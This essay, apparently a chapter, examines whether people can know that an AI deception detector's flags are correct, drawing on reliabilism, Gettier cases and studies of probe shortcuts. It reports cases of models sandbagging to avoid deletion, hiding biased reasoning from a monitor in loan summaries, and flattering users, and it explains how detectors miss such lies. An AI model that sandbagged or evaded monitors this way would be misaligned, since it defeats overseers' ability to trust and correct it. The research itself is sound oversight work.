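Detectors raise the same problem. Suppose an AI agent chatting with a customer makes a tool call (an instruction to another program), and a probe flags the call as deceptive. The probe has raised 1,000 flags before, and investigators have since determined which were correct. In this invented example, the new flag belongs to all of the following types.

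| Type of process | Past flags | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| This probe | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| This probe in chats with customers | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| This probe on tool calls | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| This probe on tool calls in chats with customers | 20 | 10 | 50% |

If justification requires a rate of at least 75%, a user is justified in believing the flag under the first two types but not under the last two. Collecting more flags would make the four percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which one matters.

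Conee and Feldman think a solution to the generality problem must select types of belief-forming process by a general principle, agree reasonably well with what people judge to be justified, and preserve the idea that reliability is what justifies beliefs. They imagine a theory with two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence. It would give plausible results, but only because the evidence, rather than reliability, would determine which beliefs were justified.

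One proposal is to use the types of process that people recognise in everyday life. Goldman observed that people ordinarily sort processes into broad types, such as careful perception and vivid memory. Conee and Feldman object that everyday types are too numerous and too broad. A quick glance justifies the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not the belief that it has exactly 4,000 leaves. "Trusting the probe" is similarly too broad, because it covers every row of the table.

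At the other extreme, the relevant type could contain only cases that share every feature that contributed to the belief. Conee and Feldman test this with an example in which Jones sees an elm leaf with a distinctive number of notches. He divides the number by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he believes nine is the magic number for elms. Only an elm would look exactly like that, so a process with these causes always leads to a true belief, although Jones's reasoning is nonsense. This proposal would be even less helpful with a probe, because nearly every entry in the activation vector affects the score, so the type would contain only cases with almost identical activations. Most flags would be the only member of their type, with a rate of either 0% or 100%.

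In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons draws on cognitive science to define the relevant type as the full procedure by which the mind turned inputs into outputs, together with the values of all the variables that affected it. Psychologists don't yet know most of these procedures, but engineers can write out a probe's formula, weights and threshold. These were the same for every flag in the table, so the proposal identifies the probe's process but leaves open which situations should count towards its error rate. Conee and Feldman treat choosing the situations as a separate task for reliabilists, and for detectors it is harder than identifying the process.

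Mark Heller suggests that context settles which type is meant, as it does with other uses of the word "reliable". Conee and Feldman agree that this sometimes works. If Jones says that he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, jump-starting it or praying, and then calls the way he just started it reliable, everyone understands which type he means. But they reply that most claims to know something come without such a list. An auditor can specify the type by writing that the flag belongs to a class of tool calls in which 30% of flags were correct. However, a company could just as clearly cite the 95% rate for chats with customers, and context does not show that this would be the wrong rate to cite.

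According to Grote and colleagues, Stefan Buijsman holds that a process needs to be reliable only over cases similar to the one in question. The range must be wide enough to show that the connection between the belief and the fact is not accidental. This excludes types with a single member, and it explains why a good record on chat is little evidence of reliability on tool calls. Whether a process counts as reliable then depends on how similarity is measured. If cases are similar when they share topic and wording, an honest reply about fraud is similar to a dishonest one, and a probe that fires at any mention of fraud will be unreliable over that range, though it could count as reliable under another measure of similarity.

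Other philosophers doubt that the generality problem is only a problem for reliabilists. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) describes Juan Comesaña's proposal that any account of what it is to base a belief on evidence will also solve the problem. Michael Bishop argues that the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, because anyone who defends a belief by citing a record has to explain why that record is the relevant one. Conee disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013). Whoever is right about the theories, Bishop's point applies to auditors. An auditor who thinks that justification comes from evidence, and who offers a 1% false positive rate as evidence, still has to explain why a rate measured on ordinary chat is relevant to a flagged tool call.

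A reasonable practical rule is for developers to divide the cases wherever they know of a feature that changes the error rates, and to stop when the groups become too small to measure those rates well. In the invented example, this means separating tool calls from other outputs and being wary of the 50% figure, which comes from only 20 flags. The rule doesn't solve Conee and Feldman's problem, because it makes the relevant type depend on what the developers have found out. A reliabilist wanted it to depend on the facts about the process, whether or not anyone had discovered them.

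Goldman considers judging processes only by how they perform when nobody has purposely arranged the world to agree or conflict with the resulting beliefs. He does so to deal with an imaginary world in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true. This restriction may be sensible for human perception, but for a deception detector it would exclude a model that tries to defeat the detector, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

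### The clairvoyant and Mr Truetemp

Even if everyone agreed on the class of cases and a detector was reliable over all of them, some philosophers would deny that reliability is enough. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man named Norman who is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks this belief is not justified, even though the process that produced it never fails.

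Keith Lehrer gave a similar example in 1990. A surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp doesn't know about the device, and he accepts these thoughts without asking where they come from. Lehrer holds that Truetemp has correct information about the temperature but doesn't know what the temperature is, because he has no idea that his thoughts about it are reliable.

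Truetemp is like Armstrong's thermometer, except that he has beliefs. If Lehrer is right, a linear probe would not know that a reply was deceptive even if it had beliefs and never made a mistake, because nothing in it represents how reliable it is. The example is a weaker objection to the claim that people who use a probe can know this, since an auditor knows that the flag came from a trained detector and usually knows something about how such detectors perform. The closest parallel to Truetemp among users would be an employee who sees a red light beside a reply and immediately believes that the reply is a lie, with no idea what controls the light.

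A reliabilist can insist that Norman and Truetemp are justified. Goldman objects to requiring people to have beliefs about their own reliability because animals and young children would then have no justified beliefs. On this view, the examples seem convincing only because clairvoyance and brain implants are strange, and a detector's ignorance of its own reliability would not stop it from knowing.

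Goldman's revision of his theory may also help. He imagines that Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but that his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that almost all his memories from that age are mistaken. Jones goes on believing the memories. Goldman thinks he is unjustified, because he has strong evidence against them and would give them up if he used it properly. Under the revised theory, a belief from a reliable process is justified only if the person had no other reliable process available that would have led them to drop it. Truetemp presumably knows that people can't usually sense the exact temperature, and he could have concluded that he shouldn't trust his temperature beliefs. The revision less clearly covers Norman, because BonJour stipulates that he has no evidence either way.

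The revised theory gives a plausible account of careless users. Suppose an auditor has read that a probe often flags honest replies about fraud, but still believes its flag on a reply about fraud. The auditor is unjustified even if the flag is correct. But Goldman doesn't expect people to use every process they could, or always to gather new evidence. An auditor with no reason for doubt isn't unjustified just because another week of testing might have provided one. The probe itself satisfies the new condition trivially, since it has no second process to use.

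Goldman later took a different approach, explaining how people decide whether to call a belief justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description, people keep mental lists of processes they approve of, such as vision, and processes they don't, and they judge unfamiliar processes by their resemblance to those on the lists. Norman's power sounds like extrasensory perception, so people call his belief unjustified even when told that he is never wrong. A new kind of detector would be on neither list. People would probably trust it if they compared it to a thermometer, but might not if they compared it to a polygraph. This is a believable description of how people react to detectors, but it provides no basis for choosing which comparison to make.

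Lyons answers BonJour by restricting which processes can justify a belief without inference. The belief must come from what he calls a primal system, which involves no reasoning the person could observe by introspection and developed through both learning and innate constraints. Human vision qualifies, but Norman's clairvoyance does not if it came from something like a recent accident with radioactive waste, and Truetemp's implant is equally recent. A probe is hard to classify. It involves no train of reasoning and it learned from examples, and its restriction to weighted sums could be compared to an innate constraint. Lyons was writing about minds, though, and a detector's origins seem to matter less to its users than what it responds to.

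### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa replies that the examples concern two kinds of knowledge. A person has animal knowledge when their belief is true because of their competence, as an archer's shot can hit the target because of the archer's skill. Reflective knowledge also requires a well-founded view of how they formed the belief and why beliefs formed that way are trustworthy. Truetemp might then have animal knowledge of the temperature but not reflective knowledge. Lehrer could object that what Sosa calls animal knowledge is merely correct information. We can still use Sosa's division to describe what Truetemp has and lacks without agreeing on which kind counts as knowledge.

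A linear probe could have at most animal knowledge, and only if it had beliefs and its correct verdicts resulted from a competence at detecting deception rather than persona prompts. It cannot have reflective knowledge, because it has no way to consider its own record.

A language model judge might be able to use its own error rates to decide how confident to be in a flag. Researchers could tell it those rates and how common lies are among the replies it will see. If it flags 95% of lies and 1% of honest replies, its confidence that a flagged reply is a lie should be about 91% when it is told that 1 reply in 10 is a lie, and about 9% when it is told that 1 in 1,000 is. A judge that could repeat the figures but stayed equally confident in both cases would not be using them. Even a judge that adjusted its confidence correctly would depend on researchers having measured its error rates on the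 right kind of replies.

Auditors are in the best position to have reflective knowledge, because they can read the test results and find out how the detector works. This information can also give them reason to drop a belief. An auditor who trusts a flag without considering base rates may be right, and may even have animal knowledge if the detector is good enough. But after learning that only 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, the auditor should stop believing that the flagged reply is deceptive and read it.

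## Correct verdicts that are correct by luck

An auditor can believe a correct verdict from a detector with an excellent record and still not know that the verdict is correct. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 described people whose beliefs were true and justified but didn't seem to be knowledge. In a simple example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a clock that shows 8:14 and concludes that it is 8:14. The belief is justified, because clocks are usually right, and it happens to be true. But the clock stopped long ago, so the person would have formed the same belief by looking at it ten minutes later.

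In 1976 Alvin Goldman described a case in which the instrument, a man's eyesight, works properly. The man drives through an area where, unknown to him, most of the things that look like barns are papier-mâché façades. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes that it is a barn. The barn itself causes his belief. Many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he would have believed the same thing if he had looked at a façade. Others disagree, including Ernest Sosa, who credits the driver with animal knowledge.

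A deception detector could be in the driver's position if it also checks honest replies that look like lies. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on such replies. The model was being sarcastic, giving wrong answers as part of a game, playing a medieval peasant who couldn't have known better, or reciting or translating a deceptive line that someone else had supplied. The probes often flagged these harmless replies. If a company ran such a probe on an app for rehearsing plays, a correct flag on a real lie would resemble the driver's true belief about the real barn.

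### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers make this kind of luck precise by considering possible worlds, which are ways things could have been. Some are very like the actual world and others differ greatly. Suppose that a person S believes p in the actual world w on some basis, such as a detector's flag. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, writes d(w, w′) for the distance between two worlds and counts a world as nearby if the distance is less than some small number ε. The two main conditions are then:

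- S's belief is sensitive if, in the nearest worlds where p is false, S does not believe p on that basis.
- S's belief is safe if, in every world w′ with d(w, w′) < ε where S believes p on that basis, p is true.

If someone reads the correct time, 8:14, from a stopped clock, their belief fails both conditions. If they had looked at 8:15, they would still have believed it was 8:14, and looking a minute later is a very small change.

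Suppose that a detector flags every reply about fraud and nothing else. A bank's chatbot reads a record of a suspicious transfer and then tells the customer that there has been no fraud on her account. The detector flags the reply, so an auditor correctly believes that it is a lie. To test whether this belief is sensitive, we suppose instead that the chatbot honestly reports the transfer, and we change as little else as possible. The belief is not sensitive, because the honest reply is also about fraud, so the detector flags it too and the auditor still believes that the chatbot lied.

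Whether the auditor's belief is safe depends on the chatbot. If the chatbot lies in only a third of such conversations, it could easily have told the truth, so the belief is unsafe. But if its developers trained it never to admit fraud to a customer, it would have been honest only if they had trained it differently, and that may be too large a change to count as a nearby possibility. If so, the belief is safe even though the detector responds only to the topic. Someone could object that the belief is safe because the chatbot is consistent, and that the auditor is still right for the wrong reason. Some philosophers therefore require more than safety, for instance that the belief be true because of the believer's competence.

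Sensitivity has a different problem. An auditor who believes a flag presumably also believes that it isn't a false alarm. That second belief can't be sensitive, however good the detector is, because a false alarm would have looked the same and the auditor would still have believed that it wasn't one. Requiring sensitivity would therefore allow someone to know that a reply is a lie without knowing that the flag on it isn't a false alarm. Many epistemologists find this unacceptable and prefer safety.

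### Vandenburgh's argument

Vandenburgh uses safety to argue that accuracy is not enough to make an algorithm trustworthy. The argument has three premises:

1. People should trust an algorithm only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.
2. Knowledge requires safe belief.
3. Algorithms that use shortcuts, or that meet data unlike their training data, can give outputs that could easily have been wrong, even when those outputs are correct.

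It follows that people should not trust such algorithms, even accurate ones, if trusting an algorithm means treating its output as sufficient for belief. This conclusion does not apply to an auditor who reads every flagged reply before forming an opinion.

The first premise rests on the claim that people need knowledge before they can stop inquiring into a question and act on the answer. Some philosophers think justified belief is enough for both and would reject the premise. They could still accept that a user has less than knowledge if the other two premises are true.

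Vandenburgh's main example of a shortcut comes from a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues examined models that detect Covid in chest X-rays. The images of healthy patients and Covid patients came from two different public collections. The collections differed in irrelevant ways, such as how much space was visible above the patient's shoulders, and the models learned to use these differences. DeGrave's group then combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and the models did worse on these images. When such a model correctly diagnoses Covid, it might have given the same diagnosis to a healthy person in the same position. Since patients can easily stand a few centimetres higher or lower, the diagnosis may be unsafe.

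A change in the data can make a verdict unsafe even when the model uses no shortcut. Vandenburgh imagines a model that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy ones but mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose it diagnoses Covid in 95% of patients with either disease and in nobody else. In a hospital with 1,000 Covid patients and one SARS patient, about 0.1% of its Covid diagnoses are wrong. If the hospital has 500 SARS patients instead, a third are wrong. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby if it is probable enough given the model's output. By that standard, even the correct diagnoses are unsafe in the hospital with 500 SARS patients, much like the driver's belief about the barn.

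This proposal doesn't require a detector to withstand every conceivable trick. People can know that a zoo animal is a zebra even though a carefully painted mule would fool them, because zoos rarely paint mules. According to Vandenburgh, the importance of such manipulation depends on how likely it is where people use the algorithm. Deliberate manipulation may be a remote possibility for an X-ray model, but it is harder to dismiss for a deception detector because the monitored model might have learned to avoid detection.

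An algorithm can also use an irrelevant input without endangering any of its verdicts. In Vandenburgh's example, a model has to decide whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It computes

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers that x is 1 if z is greater than 0.5. The table compares this with a different formula, z = x + 0.6y, under the same threshold.

| x | y | x + 0.3xy | Answer | x + 0.6y | Answer |
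|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | correct | 0 | correct |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | correct | 0.6 | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | correct | 1 | correct |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | correct | 1.6 | correct |

Both formulas use y, so a tool for explaining a model's outputs could reasonably list y as a factor in either. But the first formula never gives a wrong answer, so its answers are safe. The second is correct when x and y are both 1, but it would still have answered that x was 1 if x had been 0 and y still 1. Similarly, showing that a prompt affects a probe's score doesn't show that the probe's correct verdicts are lucky. Researchers also need to show that the effect is large enough to change a verdict in a case that could easily have occurred.

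### The reliabilist's reply

Reliabilists can answer that such defects matter only if they lower accuracy. On this view, if an X-ray model appears to use the space above the shoulders, the hospital has a reason to recheck the model's accuracy, but if the model is still right 95% of the time there, the hospital has no further reason to distrust it. Images that pair healthy lungs with another patient's background may never occur in practice, so errors on them needn't count against the model.

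Vandenburgh thinks that this overlooks verdicts that are correct by luck. A model that distinguishes gulls from warblers by looking for water may be right nearly all the time, because gulls are usually near water and warblers usually aren't. But if a warbler had been in the same place as a correctly identified gull, the model would have called it a gull. A reliabilist could reply that warblers are rarely in such places.

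Reliabilist and safety accounts are closer than they appear. Reliability is measured over some class of cases, and a reliabilist may include cases that could easily have occurred but didn't, which makes reliability very similar to safety. Conversely, if only sufficiently probable errors count as nearby, a flag is safe whenever errors are rare enough among the detector's flags, which is almost what a reliabilist would require. The two sides still disagree about whether a low enough chance of error is always sufficient for knowledge, and lotteries suggest that it is not.

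### Lotteries, buses and witnesses

Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. After the draw, but before the result is public, someone with a single ticket believes it has lost. The chance of error is one in a million, yet most people hesitate to say the holder knows the ticket has lost. They readily say so once the holder has read the result in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint lottery results more than one time in a million.

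If a world must be fairly probable to count as nearby, the worlds where a lottery ticket wins are remote, and the holder's belief that it lost is safe. If nearness depends on how much would have to change, those worlds are very near, because only a few balls would have had to fall differently. The second measure better fits the common judgement that the holder doesn't know the ticket lost. But applied to detectors, it implies that one realistic error could prevent knowledge even if that error almost never happened.

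Courts face a similar problem. In the Blue Bus case, a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence about who operated it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Most people think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that evidence. Yet they would take seriously an eyewitness who said the bus belonged to Blue Bus, even if such witnesses were right only 80% of the time.

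David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained the difference in 2012 by appealing to sensitivity. If another company's bus had caused the crash, Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the buses, so the statistic would have been the same, but the witness would probably have said something different. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think this matters to courts because of incentives, not because knowledge is valuable for its own sake. They argue that people would have less incentive to obey the law if courts decided cases by statistics that don't depend on what a defendant did. Similarly, if developers trained a model by penalising every reply that the fraud-topic detector flagged, honest and dishonest replies about fraud would receive the same penalty. The model might learn to avoid the topic, but the penalty would not train it to be more honest about fraud.

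Martin Smith has a different explanation. If the witness is wrong, there must be an explanation for the error, such as poor light or a lapse of memory. If the bus belonged to another company, no such explanation is needed, since one bus in five does. Smith says that evidence gives a claim normic support when, given that evidence, it would be abnormal for the claim to be false, and its falsehood would therefore need special explanation. A lottery ticket's long odds don't give normic support to the belief that it has lost, because a ticket can win without anything abnormal happening.

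It is unclear whether a probe's flag gives normic support. Engineers look for a fault when a thermometer is wrong, but when a probe flags an honest reply, they may just count it towards the 1% false alarm rate they expected. The activations and weights cause the false alarm, but having a cause doesn't make it abnormal. For it to count as a malfunction, someone would have to specify the conditions under which a properly working probe does not flag honest replies, and nobody has done so yet.

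Sarah Moss argues that people can know probabilities. A weather forecaster can know that it will probably rain without knowing that it will rain. Similarly, an auditor might know that a reply is 99% likely to be a lie without knowing that it is a lie, and this would often be enough to justify an investigation. But Moss does not think that every accurate statistic provides such knowledge. On her account, a court that has only the 80% figure may not even know that Blue Bus is probably liable, because it hasn't ruled out the possibility that this crash is an exception. Likewise, an auditor who knows only that 99% of flags are correct may not know that an unusual flagged reply is probably a lie.

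### What a score of 0.99 is about

Computing a probe's score from the activations for a particular reply doesn't ensure that the score is evidence about that reply. The fraud-topic detector also examines each reply, but it uses nothing in the reply that depends on whether the model lied.

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 replies, 1,000 of them about fraud. Of the fraud replies, 990 are lies and 10 are honest. The other 9,000 replies are all honest. The table compares the topic detector with one that responds to lying but makes more mistakes.

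| | Topic detector | Lie-responsive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged, out of 990 | 990 | 891 |
| Honest replies about fraud flagged, out of 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Other honest replies flagged, out of 9,000 | 0 | 8 |
| Flags that are correct | 99% | 99% |
| All verdicts that are correct | 99.9% | 98.9% |

A score of 0.99 would be accurate for flags from either detector. For the topic detector, the score is the share of replies about fraud that are lies, so someone who already knows a reply's topic learns nothing from the flag. The other detector flags 90% of the lies about fraud and 10% of the honest replies about fraud. For someone who knows the topic, its flag raises the chance of a lie from 99% to about 99.9%. Its flag is therefore evidence about whether this particular reply is a lie, even though the topic detector has the better overall record.

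Researchers can test whether a score is evidence about a particular reply or only about its class by comparing lies and honest replies on the same topic. If the score doesn't separate them, it is evidence only about the class. Researchers should also hold the system prompt and style fixed, because the score could depend on either of them instead of the topic. A detector that passes all these comparisons might still depend on a feature that nobody has considered, so it is hard to know when to stop testing.

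All evidence is statistical in the end, since people trust eyewitnesses, like detectors, because they are usually right. But the statistics are of different kinds. A witness's record can show how much the testimony depends on what happened, while the share of buses that belong to one company shows only how common those buses are. High accuracy alone doesn't establish that dependence. Where deception is rare, a monitor that always answers "honest" is usually right, even though its answer is the same whether or not there is deception.

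If the replies differ from the training data, 0.99 may also be wrong for the class as a whole, and then the auditor doesn't even know the probability.

### Detectors that met new kinds of lie

If a detector has learned to recognise lying itself, it should work on kinds of lie that were absent from its training data. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. Earlier detectors had often failed on new kinds of lie, possibly because their training data contained lies that researchers had written and inserted as the model's replies. So the team collected lies that models produced themselves, gathering about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

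In one setting, the model denied a fact under pressure while speaking for a client, but stated it correctly when asked neutrally. In another, the system prompt told a chess model that its developers would delete it if its rating rose above 1,200, and it chose a weaker move. A third setting used examples to teach the model that any answer marked with a star was correct. The model then chose a wrong starred answer and gave a plausible justification that didn't mention the star. Other settings tested whether models changed their answers to agree with a user.

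To label the responses, Hopkins and colleagues first looked for signs of deception, such as a conflict between a model's answer under pressure and its answer to a neutral question. They then had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information about the correct answers, which changed about 25% of the labels. In the self-sycophancy setting, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when it appears to be the model's own, 46% of the labels were unstable. GPT-5's agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60% to 100% across seven categories, but these figures are rough because each category had at most ten examples. The team say they find even their best labels difficult to trust.

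Before training any detectors, the researchers asked models directly whether a response was a lie. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, had an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with simple prompts. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the prompt, and smaller models were near chance. Models generally did better on another AI system's responses than on their own.

The team then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "A" for a lie and "B" for the truth. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it levelled off at 0.70–0.75, only slightly better than prompting the same models without fine-tuning. Neither training for longer nor combining data from more settings closed the gap. Fine-tuning Qwen3-235B was inconclusive, partly because its scores were already high.

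Hopkins and colleagues give three possible explanations for the failure:

- A model may have no access to the causes of its own answers. In the star setting, the process that writes the justification might not receive any information about why the model chose the answer. The model would then be inventing a plausible reason, with nothing to conceal, and training couldn't teach it to report a cause it can't detect. This fits the finding that models judged other systems better than themselves, although the team didn't examine the mechanism.
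- Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and an unsure model may agree with a user just because the wording of the question tipped the balance. A detector trained on such cases may learn to recognise agreement.
- The context may change what the model believes. A model playing a company spokesperson might, within that role, believe what it says about a product recall. The label would then be wrong, and the detector would learn to recognise a change of context.

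Any of these would let a detector do well on familiar settings by learning their surface features. The pattern of successes supports this. A detector trained on one setting where models denied having an ability also worked on the chess setting, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Surface similarity predicted success better than the team's categories of lies did. The team used a fine-tuning method that changes only a small set of added weights, so other methods might generalise better.

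These failures don't show that the detectors' correct flags on familiar lies were lucky. A botanist who can identify only oaks may still know that a tree is an oak. The flags were lucky if the detector would also have flagged similar honest replies, such as those in which a model agrees with a user who is right. An AUROC of 0.95 isn't enough to determine whether it would have, because it doesn't show how many honest replies in the test data shared the surface features of the lies.

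The results are more clearly a problem for verdicts of "honest". If a detector misses a new type of lie, an auditor who relies on it will believe that a reply is honest whether or not it is a lie of that type. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) provides an extreme example. On a mix of instructed and spontaneous lies, its detectors had an AUROC of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. At the threshold in use, however, they flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The paper doesn't take this as strong evidence that the detectors are broken, because the lies they missed were subtle.

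With the larger model, 98 out of 100 spontaneous lies would receive the same verdict as an honest reply. If an auditor believes an uninstructed reply is honest because of the detector's verdict, that belief is therefore insensitive. It might still be safe if the model hardly ever lies spontaneously, but the auditor would need separate evidence of that, since the verdict adds almost nothing.

### Shortcuts in instruction-pair probes

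A probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' first one, might detect only the instruction.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked Gemma 3 models factual questions under system prompts that called for either honest or deliberately false answers. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie, so it may not have deceived. The probe distinguished these examples from the honest ones about as well as it distinguished actual lies. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.998 for verified lies and 0.999 for correct answers given under the lying instruction, and on the 27-billion-parameter model the figures were 1.000 and 0.998.

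The probe might be detecting an intention to deceive, which a model could have even when it answers correctly. Kumar accepts that this is possible but thinks it more likely that the probe recognises the type of prompt. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes while varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. They infer that the probes capture intent rather than content. But the performance of a probe that only recognised types of prompt would also depend heavily on the choice of instructions, so this result is consistent with both explanations.

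One of Natarajan and colleagues' examples is hard to reconcile with a probe that simply detects intent to deceive. A model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before two crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that this probe may classify a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the same answer correctly.

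Von Klinski and colleagues looked for the features that probes confuse with truth. They built three tests in which a feature that usually goes with truth goes with falsehood instead. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the conversation reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to produce a false answer than a true one. In the persona-belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not say so. In the compliance test, the model must put its answer in square brackets, and the researchers insert either a correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets.

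The table gives the AUROCs of four probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The first column is for the test described earlier, in which true and false answers follow the same persona prompt.

| Probe | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instruction pairs | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play scenarios | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
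| Cooney, asks "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe from von Klinski | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all the earlier probes scored below chance except one, which tends to give inverted results on the other tests too. These probes seem to have partly learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth. A probe could then correctly flag a reply because it disobeyed an instruction, and might also have flagged an honest reply that disobeyed in the same way.

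The researchers trained the new probe on true and false statements, some of which followed an instruction to give the wrong answer, so obeying no longer always meant telling the truth in the training data. The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the training data were designed to remove these confusions. The high score on the shared-persona test is better evidence of improvement because the training data contained no such personas. Other shortcuts probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with a shared persona.

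More varied training data can also make a probe less dependent on style. Kumar asked models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate, poet and robot, which reduced the probe's average AUROC on the 27-billion-parameter model to 0.485. A probe trained on four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. But Kumar also switched to a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921, so the extra styles account for only part of the improvement. The new probe may also be better at detecting the instruction to lie, whatever the style.

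Some of these failures show that a correct flag is insensitive, but the flag could still be safe. For the shared-persona test, von Klinski and colleagues inserted truthful answers after prompts such as the flat-earther prompt. The models had answered those questions falsely in that role, so a truthful answer may not be a nearby possibility. In Kumar's data, by contrast, the models often gave correct answers when instructed to lie. If those answers were honest, a correct flag in that setting could easily have been a false alarm.

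Neither experiment shows what happens when a model deceives without being instructed to. A probe that detects instructions could miss such a lie. If it did flag one, researchers would need honest replies from models that were also uninstructed to tell whether the flag depended on the lie.

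## How the true answer is fixed for a hidden property

Researchers measure a monitor's error rates by comparing its verdicts with labels, so the labels need to be right. Some labels are easy to check. A driver who wonders whether a barn is a façade can walk round the back, and a hospital can check an X-ray model's diagnosis with a laboratory test. An auditor can often check whether a chatbot's statement was false, but the statement is a lie only if the model believed it was false. Researchers cannot observe that belief, so they infer it from the model's other statements and behavior.

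Wrong labels distort measured error rates. Suppose researchers label 100 replies as lies, but the model believed what it said in 20 of them. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 80, so its measured true positive rate would be 80%. A detector that responded to whatever led the researchers to apply the label would flag all 100 and score higher. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate error rates without true labels, but only by making other assumptions.

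Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem. *Telling FIBS* (2026) introduces 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contain knowing falsehoods. The "ground truth" for checking the labels was the judgement of another language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If Claude makes the same mistakes as the labelling procedure, this check won't reveal them.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had this difficulty with tests of attributes such as anxiety, because nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety and compare it with the score. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses what could support such a test. A construct is an attribute that psychologists postulate to explain behaviour. A test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports interpreting its scores as measurements of that attribute.

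Psychologists gather this evidence by testing what a theory of the attribute predicts about the scores. If people are more anxious before surgery, they should score higher on an anxiety test then. The scores should not depend mainly on something irrelevant, such as how well people read. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong.

By the same approach, a deception detector's score should rise when a model has a reason to deceive and does so, and stay the same when the model only changes its style. Kumar tested the second prediction with pirate and poet replies, and the average probe failed. A high AUROC on one data set is weaker evidence of construct validity than passing these tests, because it shows only that the scores agree with one set of labels.

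A single name may also cover several attributes. Natarajan and colleagues compared probes on ten deception data sets. Even when they matched probes to types of deception after seeing the results, the mean AUROC was only 0.797. This may be because the data sets involve different internal states that people all call "deception", though weak probes or bad labels could also explain the result.

### Reflexes and strategies

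Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They set aside problems like flattery. Developers can measure and train away such problems by ordinary means, but a strategic deceiver might subvert those means.

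One scale of deception comes from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by looking like a stick, which it can't stop doing. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and only when it feels threatened. A poker player, the only strategic deceiver of the three, bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe, and would play differently against someone who was sure to call.

One way to place a behaviour on this scale is to change what the target believes. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably only learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.

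Other cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing that way without representing why. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, because the task was narrow, but they think only further investigation could settle the question.

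A test set that mixes reflexes with strategies can give misleading results, because the two may have little in common inside a model. If a detector caught every strategic lie but missed every reflex, its measured true positive rate would depend mostly on how many reflexes the researchers included.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

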